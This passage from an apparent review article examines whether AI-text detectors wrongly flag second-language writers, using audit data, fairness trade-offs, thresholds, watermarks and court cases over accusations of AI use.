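For native speakers, Binoculars scored exactly 87.5% against each of five models. It most likely caught every essay by those models, and its only errors were the same human essays wrongly flagged each time. If so, its false positive rate for native speakers was about 25%. The same calculation gives 2% at A2, 4% to 5% at B1 and 8% at B2. Weighted by the number of writers, these rates average 5%, which is the overall rate set by the threshold, so the estimate is probably close. For Fast-DetectGPT, the rates are about 7% at A2, 4% to 5% at B1, 4% at B2 and 15% for native speakers.

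These two detectors therefore reversed the usual bias, and Binoculars flagged the weakest writers least often. Learners' mistakes probably made their wording less predictable, as they did in Czech. The native speakers wrote only 146 essays, so the 25% is imprecise, but the difference of about 20 points from the learners is too large to be chance. Li and Wan warn that detectors may unfairly penalise writers with low proficiency, although in their own data Binoculars flagged native speakers more often than learners.

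### Learner status, dialect and formality

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covered more kinds of writing. It pairs each of about 208,000 human texts with a machine-written version to test whether detectors treat groups of people or styles differently. The researchers ran four publicly available detectors at their default thresholds and reported the share of human texts that each one correctly identified as human. The false positive rates in the table are 100% minus that share.

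| Human texts | Desklib | E5 | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays by non-learners | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| School essays by English learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| Short texts in Standard American English | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |
| Short texts in African American English | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Text messages in Singapore English | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
| Sentences in standard English | 59% | 45% | 70% | 3% |
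| Sentences in "Gen Z" slang | 88% | 96% | 96% | 1% |

All four detectors flagged English learners more often than other students, by 2 to 8 percentage points. That gap is small compared with the rate of false flags in both groups. E5 flagged three-quarters of the other students' essays, so anyone using it at this threshold would wrongly accuse most of a class.

School grade made no consistent difference. RADAR flagged 43% of the grade 8 essays and between 25% and 33% in later grades, while E5 flagged between 73% and 82% in every grade. Desklib flagged at most 11% in any grade, which is lower than its rate for either learners or non-learners. All these essays come from the same collection, so Desklib's exact rates seem to depend a good deal on which essays the researchers sampled.

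Dialect and slang affected the three trained classifiers much more than learner status did. E5 flagged 3% of the texts in Standard American English and 65% of those in Singapore English. Dialect alone may not explain the whole difference, because the Singapore texts are text messages from a separate source. Messages and single sentences also give a detector very little text to analyze. ZipPy, which estimates how predictable a text is by how well it compresses, passed nearly all the short texts but flagged most of the essays.

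The classifiers' treatment of slang is hard to reconcile with the idea that formal, standard English looks most machine-like. They may instead have handled unfamiliar text poorly because their training data included little informal writing. In that case, a classifier could falsely flag a person whose writing is very unlike a model's.

### Detectors trained on essays from the same exam

The main evidence against a general bias is the 2024 work by the testing company ETS that Hao cites in reply to the Stanford study. The researchers built detectors for GRE essays and found no bias against non-native English speakers. Yang Jiang, who led the work, reports that the detectors were close to 100% accurate.

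A very accurate detector can wrongly flag non-native speakers only slightly more often than native speakers. If non-native speakers wrote half of the human essays in a test and the detector wrongly flags 1% of all those essays, the two groups' rates can differ by at most two percentage points, even if every wrongly flagged essay is by a non-native speaker.

In a related ETS study, *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on machine-written essays and on human essays that candidates wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, in answer to the same two questions. The detectors used perplexity and measurements from e-rater, the software that helps score the GRE. The e-rater measurements include errors in grammar, punctuation and word use, as well as word length and organisation.

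Suppose a non-native candidate writes an essay with a perplexity of 15 and a dozen grammatical errors, and a model writes one with the same perplexity and no errors (invented figures). A detector that measures only perplexity cannot tell them apart. A classifier trained on real GRE essays can learn that low perplexity combined with errors points to a person, because its training data includes many such essays labelled as human. Zhong and colleagues describe the models' language as "almost impeccable", so a candidate's errors are evidence that a person wrote the essay.

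Using the same questions for human and machine texts also prevents a classifier from telling them apart by genre. If the human training texts were news articles and the machine texts were exam essays, the classifier could learn to recognise exam essays and would then flag real candidates. A similar problem probably explains why the classifier whose only human training texts were free-form prose flagged half of scientific prose.

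This protection is available mainly to organisations like ETS. Hao points out that a standardised test has fixed questions, a set time and a large supply of authentic answers. A university lecturer who sets a new essay every term has none of these. GRE candidates are applying to graduate school, so the results are weak evidence about beginners. ETS was also testing its own detectors.

### Current commercial detectors

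Most of the detectors in these audits are free research tools, while schools and universities tend to use commercial services. Recent independent tests of those services found very few false positives, but the test data seldom show which texts are by second-language writers.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial services on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. The passages were news articles, blog posts, extracts from novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Depending on the genre, Pangram flagged 0% to 0.8% of the passages, GPTZero 0% to 2.4%, and Originality.ai 0% to 2.2%.

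These are best-case figures. For every detector and genre, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate on the same texts they were testing. For Pangram, the best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A real user would not know which threshold to choose. Some of the reviewers and job applicants may have been second-language writers, but the study does not identify them, so it cannot show whether detectors flag them more or less often than other writers.

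Epoch AI, a research organisation, used the services' default verdicts instead. In a test of the versions available in June 2026, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages of about 500 words, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Each service also caught at least 99% of the machine passages written from a simple prompt, so the low rates were not due to a general failure to flag text. But the 99 human authors were well-known bloggers, published fiction writers and scientists, a very different group from B1 students taking a timed exam.

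The best direct evidence on second-language writers comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a study of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words. The researchers counted an essay as machine-written only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence.

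GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. Applicants had to submit an English test if they had not attended an English-language university, so the group with test scores should include many second-language writers. The comparison is fair because everyone answered the same questions for the same purpose.

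The paper leaves some doubt, however, because it does not give separate false positive rates for the groups. Applicants to a competitive programme also write better English than most learners, and have time to revise or ask a friend for help. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software but was not an author of the study.

In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. There was no such gap before ChatGPT, so greater AI use by international applicants is a more likely explanation than severe bias against second-language writers.

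Second-language writers may also use AI in ways that make it hard to say whether a flag is correct. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. The paper warns that English learners who use AI to translate face an added risk. A student who drafts an essay alone and then asks a chatbot to correct the grammar could get the same result as one who had the chatbot write the whole essay, even where the rules allow help with grammar. An error rate measured only on unaided writing would not include such cases.

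*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites Turnitin's own finding of a significant gap only in short texts. GPTZero's claim to have cleared the Stanford TOEFL essays also comes from the vendor, though the admissions study gives it some independent support.

### What explains the disagreement

The table compares the audits that looked for a difference between the two groups. A positive gap means more false flags for second-language writers.

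| Study | Human texts | Detectors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL essays, 88 by US eighth-graders | 7 available in early 2023 | +56 points on average |
| Stowe and colleagues | 10,664 US school essays by learners, 31,079 by others | 16 publicly available | From −2.2 to +18 points, median +1.3 |
| Li and Wan | 4,992 essays by Asian learners, 146 by native speakers | 10 publicly available | About −21 points for Binoculars; 7 of 10 least accurate on native speakers |
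| Basu and colleagues | 3,996 US school essays by learners, 4,000 by others | 4 publicly available | +2 to +8 points |
| Jiang and colleagues | GRE essays | ETS's own, trained on GRE essays | No bias found |
| Isley and colleagues | Master's applications from before ChatGPT | GPTZero | No gap found |

Different thresholds explain a good part of the disagreement. Two of these studies tested Desklib on samples from the same collection of American school essays. At its default threshold, it flagged learners 8 percentage points more often than other students, but at the threshold Stowe and colleagues chose, the gap was 0.1 points. The default flagged 15% to 23% of the human essays and the other threshold only about 2%, so far fewer errors could fall unevenly on the two groups. The samples also differ, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large change.

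A badly chosen threshold can also make an unbiased detector look biased. In results that Li and Wan reproduce from RAID, a general benchmark for detectors, GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.95, those figures fell to 0.05% and 1.7%. Park and colleagues, who also used 0.5, got almost the same rates from these two detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers, so the writers' first language may have had little to do with the errors. RADAR, however, flagged only 3.5% of the RAID texts but most of the manuscripts. Academic style could explain that difference as easily as second-language English.

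Changing the threshold cannot explain why Binoculars flagged native speakers more often than learners in the Asian data but slightly less often in the American data. The comparison group probably matters most. American schoolchildren make many mistakes whether or not they are learning English, so native speakers' essays in that group may differ less from learners' essays than an adult native speaker's would. The second-language writers' level also matters, because errors may protect a writer from being flagged by Binoculars, and B2 writers make fewer errors than A2 writers.

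Training data and the quality of the detector explain much of the rest. The largest gaps in the American essays came from detectors that could barely recognise machine writing in those essays. ETS's detectors and GPTZero showed no gap and made few errors of any kind, but the human texts in those tests came from people applying to graduate school. None of these studies tested a current commercial detector on essays by A2 or B1 writers alongside native speakers' answers to the same questions, so the low error rates may not extend to students still learning the language.

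## What fair detection would require

Most of the audits compared false positive rates, but a detector can treat two groups equally in one respect and unequally in another. Three standards of fairness matter here:

- Equal false positive rates: people who wrote their own essays are equally likely to get a flag in both groups.
- Equal detection rates: machine-written essays are equally likely to get a flag, whichever group submits them.
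- Equal reliability: a flagged essay is equally likely to be machine-written in both groups.

The false positive rate is an honest student's risk of being wrongly accused. A misconduct panel sees only the flagged essays, so it needs to know how often a flag is correct.

### A worked example with 1,000 essays

In an invented example, native speakers submit 800 essays and second-language writers submit 200, and a model wrote 10% of the essays in each group. A detector catches 90% of the machine-written essays in both groups, but it wrongly flags 1% of the human-written essays from native speakers and 5% of those from second-language writers.

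| | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays | 80 | 20 |
| Machine-written and flagged | 72 | 18 |
| Human-written essays | 720 | 180 |
| Human-written but flagged | 7.2 | 9 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 72 of 79.2 (91%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |

This detector meets the standard of equal detection but fails the other two. Second-language writers submitted a fifth of the essays but received more than half of the false flags. A panel that believed every flag would be wrong about one in eleven flagged essays by native speakers and one in three by second-language writers.

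Flags become less reliable when fewer people use AI, as in the earlier example with 250 essays. The next table uses the same error rates and changes only the share of machine-written essays.

| Machine-written share in both groups | Flag is right, native speakers | Flag is right, second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 5% | 83% | 49% |
| 2% | 65% | 27% |
| 1% | 48% | 15% |

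A share of 10% is not far-fetched. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites a survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into their assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. (The survey counted students, not essays.)

These rates are also per essay. If a student writes 40 essays during a degree and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 33% at a 1% rate and 87% at a 5% rate. The errors are probably not independent, because a student's writing habits could trigger the detector every time. In that case, fewer students would get false flags, but some would get several and look like repeat offenders.

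### Why the standards conflict

Both groups in the example used AI equally often, so lowering the second-language false positive rate to 1% would satisfy all three standards. If one group used AI more than the other, that change would no longer satisfy all three.

The conflict first drew attention in a dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together, because recorded reoffending in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. In the terms used for detectors, the equation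 behind this result is:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r × detection rate

If a detector's flags are equally reliable for two groups and it detects the same share of machine-written essays in each, but the groups differ in how many of their essays are machine-written as a share of the total, then their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose native speakers had a model write 10% of their essays and second-language writers 30%, and that for both groups the detector catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A flag would then be right 91% of the time for native speakers and 97% of the time for second-language writers. The detector could bring the second figure down to 91% in two ways, neither of which would help anyone. It could flag 3.9% of honest second-language writers, almost four times the rate for honest native speakers, or it could keep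 the 1% rate and catch only 23% of the machine-written essays that second-language writers submit.

The equation has one useful exception. If a detector never flags human writing, every flag is correct in both groups, and the detection rates can also be equal, even if they are well below 100%. But a test cannot establish a false positive rate of exactly zero. When Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 human passages, for example, the true rate could still have been up to about 0.6%.

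In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores. Applied to detection, their three conditions are that a score of 70% means a 70% chance that the text is machine-written in each group, that human texts get the same average score in each group, and that machine texts do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of machine text. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those cases.

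This theorem is stricter because it also covers essays that the detector does not flag. If a detector has no false positives and catches 60% of machine text, and the two groups' rates of use are again 10% and 30%, about 4% of the unflagged essays by native speakers would be machine-written, compared with about 15% of those by second-language writers. Since nobody is punished for an unflagged essay, eliminating false positives would be enough to make accusations fair in this sense.

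Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the trade-off is the same whether software or people assign the scores, so a university that bans detectors and relies on its teachers' judgement still faces it. Hiding the writer's background from the detector does not help either, because the text itself can differ between groups.

Rates of AI use do seem to differ between groups. In the American admissions study, GPTZero flagged many more international applicants than domestic ones in 2025, probably because the international applicants used AI more. Where rates differ, equal reliability is probably the standard to give up, since fairness here is mainly meant to protect people who did their own work. Error rates should also be low, because no school should use a detector that wrongly flags three-quarters of every group, even though it treats the groups equally.

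### Moving the threshold

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for everyone. In the first example, it might cut the false positive rate to 0.1% for native speakers and 0.5% for second-language writers, but the detector would then miss 40 of the 100 machine-written essays instead of 10. False flags would fall from about 16 to fewer than two, and a flag would be right 99% of the time for native speakers and 93% for second-language writers. Second-language writers would still be five times as likely to get a false flag, but the gap would be 0.4 percentage points instead of four.

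A single threshold may also work poorly for some kinds of writing. *READER* (2026) tested existing detectors with the best possible single threshold for all its test texts, then with the best possible threshold for each subject area. Most detectors were less accurate with the single threshold. A university using separate thresholds for lab reports and reflective essays would need to measure the error rates for each.

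A university could instead set a different threshold for second-language writers, so that both groups had a false positive rate of 1%. If this lowered the detection rate for second-language writers' machine-written essays from 90% to 70%, native speakers could reasonably object. The university would also have to know who counts as a second-language writer. Nationality and English test scores are poor guides, and anyone who wanted the more lenient threshold could claim the status. Setting thresholds by nationality might also break discrimination law.

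Even perfect records would not make it obvious which group needs the leniency. In the set of essays by Asian learners and native speakers, Binoculars seems to have flagged the native speakers far more often, so the adjustment would have to favour them. Proficiency matters too, and each added category needs its own sample of human-written essays. Even with 500 essays in a category, if a detector flags 5, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

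*MoSEs* (2025) avoids the question of status by estimating a threshold from the text itself. It finds reference texts in a similar style and learns how the best threshold varies with features of the writing. In simplified form:

probability = σ(threshold estimated from the text's features − detector's score)

The function σ turns the difference between the score and the threshold into a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when the two are equal. A plain essay and an ornate one by the same person could have different thresholds. But a chatbot can write plainly on request, so a more lenient threshold for plain prose may let more chatbot text pass as human.

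### Better training data and longer texts

Training a detector on second-language writing addresses the problem more directly, and the ETS detectors for GRE essays are the best evidence that it can work. Basu and colleagues also recommend more varied training data and regular checks for bias. Suitable texts are hard to get. Almost any essay written before ChatGPT is safe to label as human, but those essays are getting old, and newer ones are safe to label only if someone supervised the writing. Hao warns that developers must keep re-testing detectors because both human writing and the models change.

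A detector that learns to treat language errors as a sign of human authorship also gives learners a reason to leave errors in, because carefully corrected work would look more like a machine's. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who lost a possible job after a client's detectors flagged her sample, told Johnston that she now sometimes leaves out commas in the hope of looking human.

Training a detector cannot remove real overlap between human and machine writing. Ghosal and colleagues describe an upper limit on any detector's performance that depends on the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if both sources produce each text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

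share of correct rankings ≤ 1/2 + distance − distance² / 2

If the distance from machine text were 0.8 for native speakers' writing and 0.5 for second-language writers' (invented figures), a detector comparing one human text with one machine text could rank them correctly at most 98% of the time for native speakers and 88% for second-language writers.

Human and machine writing are easier to tell apart in longer texts, which is a good reason to refuse a verdict on short ones. Turnitin suggests a minimum of 300 words, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes that most detectors recommend some minimum. Hao points out that it is meaningless to ask whether a person or a machine wrote a single word. But refusing verdicts on short texts leaves teachers without help on short assignments, which are what beginners in a language tend to write. Combining several short pieces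 by one student gives a detector more text, but if the student's ordinary style triggers the detector, more text in that style will not correct the mistake.

### Evidence of how a text came about

The remaining alternative is to examine how the text was written. Hao describes how a test can record keystrokes, timing and revisions. People composing an essay pause, type in bursts and go back to change things. These patterns are largely missing when someone pastes in a finished text, and they look different when someone retypes it from another screen.

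Such records are easiest to collect in a supervised test on the organiser's computers. Collecting them at a university would mean monitoring students at home, and second-language writers may have unusual records for innocent reasons. For example, if a student drafts in Chinese, translates the draft by hand and pastes in the result, the record will contain few of the expected pauses. Drafts and version histories are less intrusive, but students who don't keep them shouldn't be worse off.

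Two rulings by the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education cases, show that process evidence can help either side. In the case described in Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), a marketing student in Groningen submitted a thesis with AI-generated errors in the reference list. He said he had only asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and he had an earlier version without the errors. The examiners still found fraud, because three sources cited in the main text were missing from the list and they assumed that AI had invented them. The judge found a suitable source for each of the three online, and the court accepted the student's explanation.

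A law student in Maastricht was less successful. Linthorst (2026) reports in *AI in scriptie is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter* that she denied using AI and blamed wrong dates, titles and page numbers on lack of time, a bad internet connection and incomplete notes. She also mentioned her dyslexia. She handed in the notes, but the judge did not find the errors in them and concluded that fraud was the best explanation.

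Hao also describes a text-matching method for exams with only a few fixed questions. The examiners generate perhaps 200 AI essays for each question and look for long overlaps with the candidates' essays. The program, GPTCollider, can sometimes reveal AI essays that a person has partly rewritten, which most detectors handle badly. Candidates can also see the matching passages and dispute them, which is hard to do with only a score. Examiners would need to ignore any overlap that comes from the question itself, and the method is impractical for a lecturer who sets new questions every term.

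Given these limits, Hao advises examiners to know a detector's error rates, expect different detectors to disagree about the same essay, and support any flag with other evidence. They should not ask a chatbot whether it wrote the essay, because its answers are highly unreliable. Hao wants institutions, not individual teachers, to set the rules, and suggests comparing take-home essays with supervised ones. That comparison needs care with second-language writers, who may write much worse English without a dictionary or time to revise.

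### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to text while the model generates it. In a common version, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two halves, usually called green and red. It makes the green tokens somewhat more likely, then divides the vocabulary again for the next token. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program with the key can count the green tokens.

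A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about half the time. In a text of 200 tokens, that means about 100 green ones, give or take about 7. A watermarked text might have 140. A person would get that many by chance less than once in ten million texts.

The false positive rate therefore need not depend on the writer's style, since common words are as likely to be green as rare ones. This is the main attraction of watermarks for second-language writers. However, the division depends on the previous token, so most of "on the other hand" has the same colours every time it appears. A writer who repeats the phrase could collect many green tokens by bad luck, unless the program counts each pair of tokens only once.

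Predictable text carries a weaker watermark. If the software makes green tokens four times as likely relative to red ones, the model will pick a green token 80% of the time where many words would fit and half the probability is on green tokens. After "The meeting will take", where "place" has a probability of 0.9, the model will usually pick "place" whatever its colour, and the average share of green tokens is only about 58%. A detector needs about 70 tokens to reach five standard deviations above chance when the share is 80%, and nearly 1,000 when it is 58%. It could therefore easily miss a chatbot's formulaic letter, but a person who writes formulaic letters would be no more likely than anyone else to be falsely flagged.

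Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark. Ghosal and colleagues report another limit: the share of paraphrased texts that a watermark detector flags can't exceed its false positive rate plus the distance between paraphrased and human writing. With a false positive rate of 1% and a distance of 0.2, the detector would catch at most 21% of the paraphrased texts. But later work in their survey found that paraphrasing only dilutes the watermark, which becomes detectable again if the text is long enough.

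Watermarks work only if developers add them. Hao notes that nobody can add one to models already in circulation, so people who want to avoid detection can use those. Although a watermark is good evidence that a model produced a text, its absence is little evidence of who wrote it.

### When the flag is right but the penalty is disputed

A watermark detector would also flag an essay that a student wrote in Spanish and translated with a chatbot. The flag would be accurate, because the model generated the English words, but the student might reasonably say that the essay was their own.

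Which flags count as mistakes depends on the university's rules about chatbot use. In the first example, the detector flagged 27 essays by second-language writers, of which 18 were machine-written. Suppose that a chatbot had corrected the grammar in six of the other nine. If the university allows this, 18 of the 27 flags are right, or 67%. If it treats corrected essays as machine-written, 24 of the same 27 flags are right, or 89%.

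Mixed authorship may already be common. Bergshoeff (2026), in *RTL*, reports that a Dutch broadcaster analysed hundreds of master's theses from twelve universities and found traces of generative AI in 59% of them. In 14%, a chatbot had written more than half of the text, and 6% seemed to be almost entirely AI-generated. One student still felt like the author because the thoughts were their own. Many Dutch students write their theses in English, but the figures don't show how much of the AI text was translation or polishing.

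The argument for allowing language help is that a thesis in economics should test economics. A ban disadvantages second-language writers more, because native speakers already have fluent English. But employers and other universities may take a degree taught in English as evidence that a graduate can write it. In an English test such as TOEFL, examiners are measuring the language itself, so help with it would make the score meaningless. Hao suggests that test designers may need to reconsider how much weight to give grammar and spelling if AI tools can reliably handle them.

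Disclosure is a possible compromise. One master's programme at Erasmus University Rotterdam allows AI only if students hand in a statement with their prompts and the output they used, so that teachers can still judge students' own skills. A student there had ChatGPT compile her reference lists, gave no statement for one assignment and an incomplete one for the next, and lost her case at the Council of State. Linthorst explains that her case differed from the Groningen one because ChatGPT created her lists but only rearranged the Groningen student's, and that the court considers a reference list a full part of the work. A disclosure rule gives examiners something to check other than style, but it will work only if students can admit to using a chatbot for grammar without losing marks or coming under suspicion.

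### Universities and the courts

Hao argues against banning detectors, comparing them to cars, which we regulate rather than ban even though they cause accidents. Hao also thinks policy has relied too much on the small Stanford study, but Hao's evidence against that study comes from standardised tests, not ordinary coursework.

Do, who runs an education technology company, argues that a detector's score can justify a closer look but should never decide a case. Universities, in Do's view, should also publish the false positive rate they assume and apply it to the number of papers they check. Vanderbilt University made this calculation in 2023. It had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, so a 1% rate implied about 750 false accusations, and the university switched the detector off. Do also cites a study that found no false positives in 160 student assignments, but a sample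 that small can't rule out a 1% rate.

Do's claim that detectors are least reliable for people who learned English later is too general, since the larger audits found small gaps, or even gaps in the other direction. The recommendation doesn't depend on that claim, because a flag that is right 91% of the time would still be too weak to convict a student by itself.

How much proof a university needs depends on where it is. In all three Dutch cases, the Council of State required AI fraud to be established beyond reasonable doubt. That standard has no agreed figure, but a flag that is wrong one time in three clearly falls short. Many universities elsewhere ask only whether misconduct is more likely than not. Under that standard, a panel could find against all 27 flagged second-language writers in the example and be wrong about nine. The Maastricht student lost without conclusive proof, so even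 the stricter standard leaves room for judgement.

American courts have mostly asked whether a university had a sound basis for its decision, and they have ruled for both students and universities. In January 2026, a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of Orion Newby, whom it had accused of using AI for a history essay. The judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason", according to Newsday. Adelphi had relied partly on Turnitin's detector and considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby's complaint, also covered by Newsday, attributed the style to his disabilities and related tutoring. According to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*, the court found that he had not used AI to cheat, but the words Newsday quotes concern the university's reasons.

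The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, an international PhD student, after examiners concluded that he had used AI in an eight-hour exam whose instructions banned it (LCW, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, 2025). Yang says the accusation was false, and he also filed a complaint of discrimination based on national origin (Best of SNO, a student-press site). A federal judge found no evidence that the decision lacked a rational basis or had an improper purpose (Mealey's, *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case*, 2025). In February 2026, a state appeals court also upheld the expulsion because substantial evidence supported it (Brown, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, 2026). Neither ruling required the judges to decide for themselves who wrote the answers.

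A case at the University of Michigan could test more directly whether style is acceptable evidence. A student with an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder says that traits related to her disabilities can look like AI, and that punishing her broke disability law. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that the judge has so far decided only that she can't sue anonymously. A second-language writer could make a similar argument about national origin, but none of these courts has ruled on one yet.

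Evidence that anyone can check tends to be more persuasive than style. A Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal from a master's programme over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references (Ali, 2026, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*). Invented sources don't always prove fraud, as the Groningen case shows, but an examiner can check whether a source exists, and a fluent second-language writer is no more likely than anyone else to invent one.

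Most disputes never reach a court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student won an internal appeal in October 2026 after receiving an F for allegedly AI-generated work. Students who are new to a country, or whose visas depend on their enrolment, may find it harder to appeal. If one group appeals less often, outcomes would be unequal even if error rates were the same for every group.

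### Publishers

Publishers have a different problem, because they can reject a manuscript without proving anything. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it had to stop accepting them temporarily. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told Johnston that he doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He also thinks editors who are suspicious of a manuscript should reject it rather than publicly accuse the writer.

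The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, is more hostile. In May 2026, it said that detectors create an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts" and that an author can lose a contract and a reputation because of a false positive. It also recognises that readers lose trust when AI-generated work is published unnoticed, so doing without detectors also harms authors.

Clarke's approach protects a writer's reputation, but it makes errors harder to find. McGraw learned about the flags only because her client mentioned them, and the client says the decision was based on experience and fit. A second-language writer who gets an ordinary rejection can't tell whether a detector played a part and has nothing to appeal. Publishers could measure the problem by running their detectors on manuscripts they accepted before ChatGPT and comparing the results for first- and second-language authors.

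## What "human-like" means when humans write differently

Researchers who call model text "human-like", or deny that it is, are making a claim about the text itself, whereas teachers and editors usually want to know who wrote it. The researchers' claim can mean at least four things. It can mean that readers can't tell the text from a person's, or that a detector classifies it as human-written. It can also mean that the text's measured features, such as word length or the share of nouns, fall within the range of human writing, or that a model's texts differ from one another as much as texts by different people do.

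A text can meet one of these standards and fail another. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had OpenAI's o1-pro write 30 articles with detailed instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI. The detector Binoculars missed 28 of them, but a majority vote of five readers who often wrote with language models caught all 30. Binoculars also caught all 30 of a plainer set by GPT-4o, on which four readers with little experience of writing with models did about as well as guessing.

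A set can fail even when every text in it passes, as it would if a program printed the same student's essay 30 times.

Whether a text passes a detector also depends heavily on the detector. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave two programs the opening of a text and two continuations, one by the original author and one by GPT-4o. One program chose the continuation whose style was closer to the opening. The other was GPT-4o. On 100 podcast transcripts, the style program picked the human continuation every time, while GPT-4o picked it 33 times, which is worse than guessing. On 100 pieces of fiction, the style program picked it 70 times and GPT-4o picked it 96 times.

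### The argument from predictability and uniformity

People often argue that model text is not human-like because it is predictable and uniform. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* links models' smaller stock of words and phrases to a narrower expressive range, and reports the author's impression that models endlessly reuse favourite transitional phrases. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises Zhivar Sourati and colleagues' analysis of more than 880,000 texts, in which language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

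Judging whether a text is "human-like" requires a standard of human writing, and that standard often comes from professionals. Gude and colleagues compared models with *The New York Times*, and Russell and colleagues took their human articles from eight American publications. If educated native prose is the norm, a text can fall short of it by being plain or repetitive, but many people write that way, including beginners in a language and engineers writing maintenance manuals.

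*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) starts from the premise that second-language academic writing is a distinct register whose recurring features make it predictable. This does not hold for all second-language writing, since learners of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers. Still, human-written thesis abstracts in Czech were nearly as predictable as machine text, so predictability alone cannot make a text inhuman.

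Predictability may be evidence of who wrote a text, since a very predictable text may be more likely to come from a model than a surprising one. The strength of that evidence depends on who else writes predictably. Among thesis abstracts, for example, low surprisal would be weak evidence of a machine.

The objection that machine text is uniform is harder to dismiss, because one learner's plain essay does not show that learners' essays are all alike. In the exam essays that Kendro and colleagues collected, lexical variety differed more among second-language writers than among essays by any one version of ChatGPT. Still, some human texts are meant to be uniform. Thirty safety notices from one company may be nearly identical, so a fair comparison needs texts by different people doing the same task under the same rules.

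Trott, in *Language models and language change*, doubts that "human text" or "model text" is a useful unit, since people differ from one another and a different prompt can change how a model writes. Li and Wan make the related point that English has different established forms in different cultures. A text that departs from American newspaper style may follow the norms of English in Singapore or Nigeria.

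### A profile of 66 features

Predictability is only one measurement, however. One could still argue that model text is not human-like because a full profile of grammar and vocabulary separates it from the writing of every group of people, including learners. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Alex Reinhart and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for such a profile.

The researchers took 12,000 English texts from six genres: academic articles, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs, and film or television scripts. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They removed every text for which any model refused or gave an unusable response, then compared each model's continuations of the remaining 8,290 with what the human authors had written next. For the comparison, they counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas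 Biber.

Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, which are built on an "-ing" verb, two to five times as often as people did. One example is "leaning on his agility", from a GPT-4o sentence about a wrestler. The models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". GPT-4o used 5.3 times as many participial clauses and 2.1 times as many nominalizations as people did, but it used passives that leave out who did the action about half as often.

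Human and machine texts can overlap even when their averages differ. For participial clauses in GPT-4o, the reported effect size is 1.38, so the average gap between its continuation and the human one was 1.38 times the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, GPT-4o used more participial clauses than the human author in about 92% of pairs and fewer in the rest. A single participial clause is therefore at most weak evidence of machine authorship, and even a text with many of them may have been written by a person.

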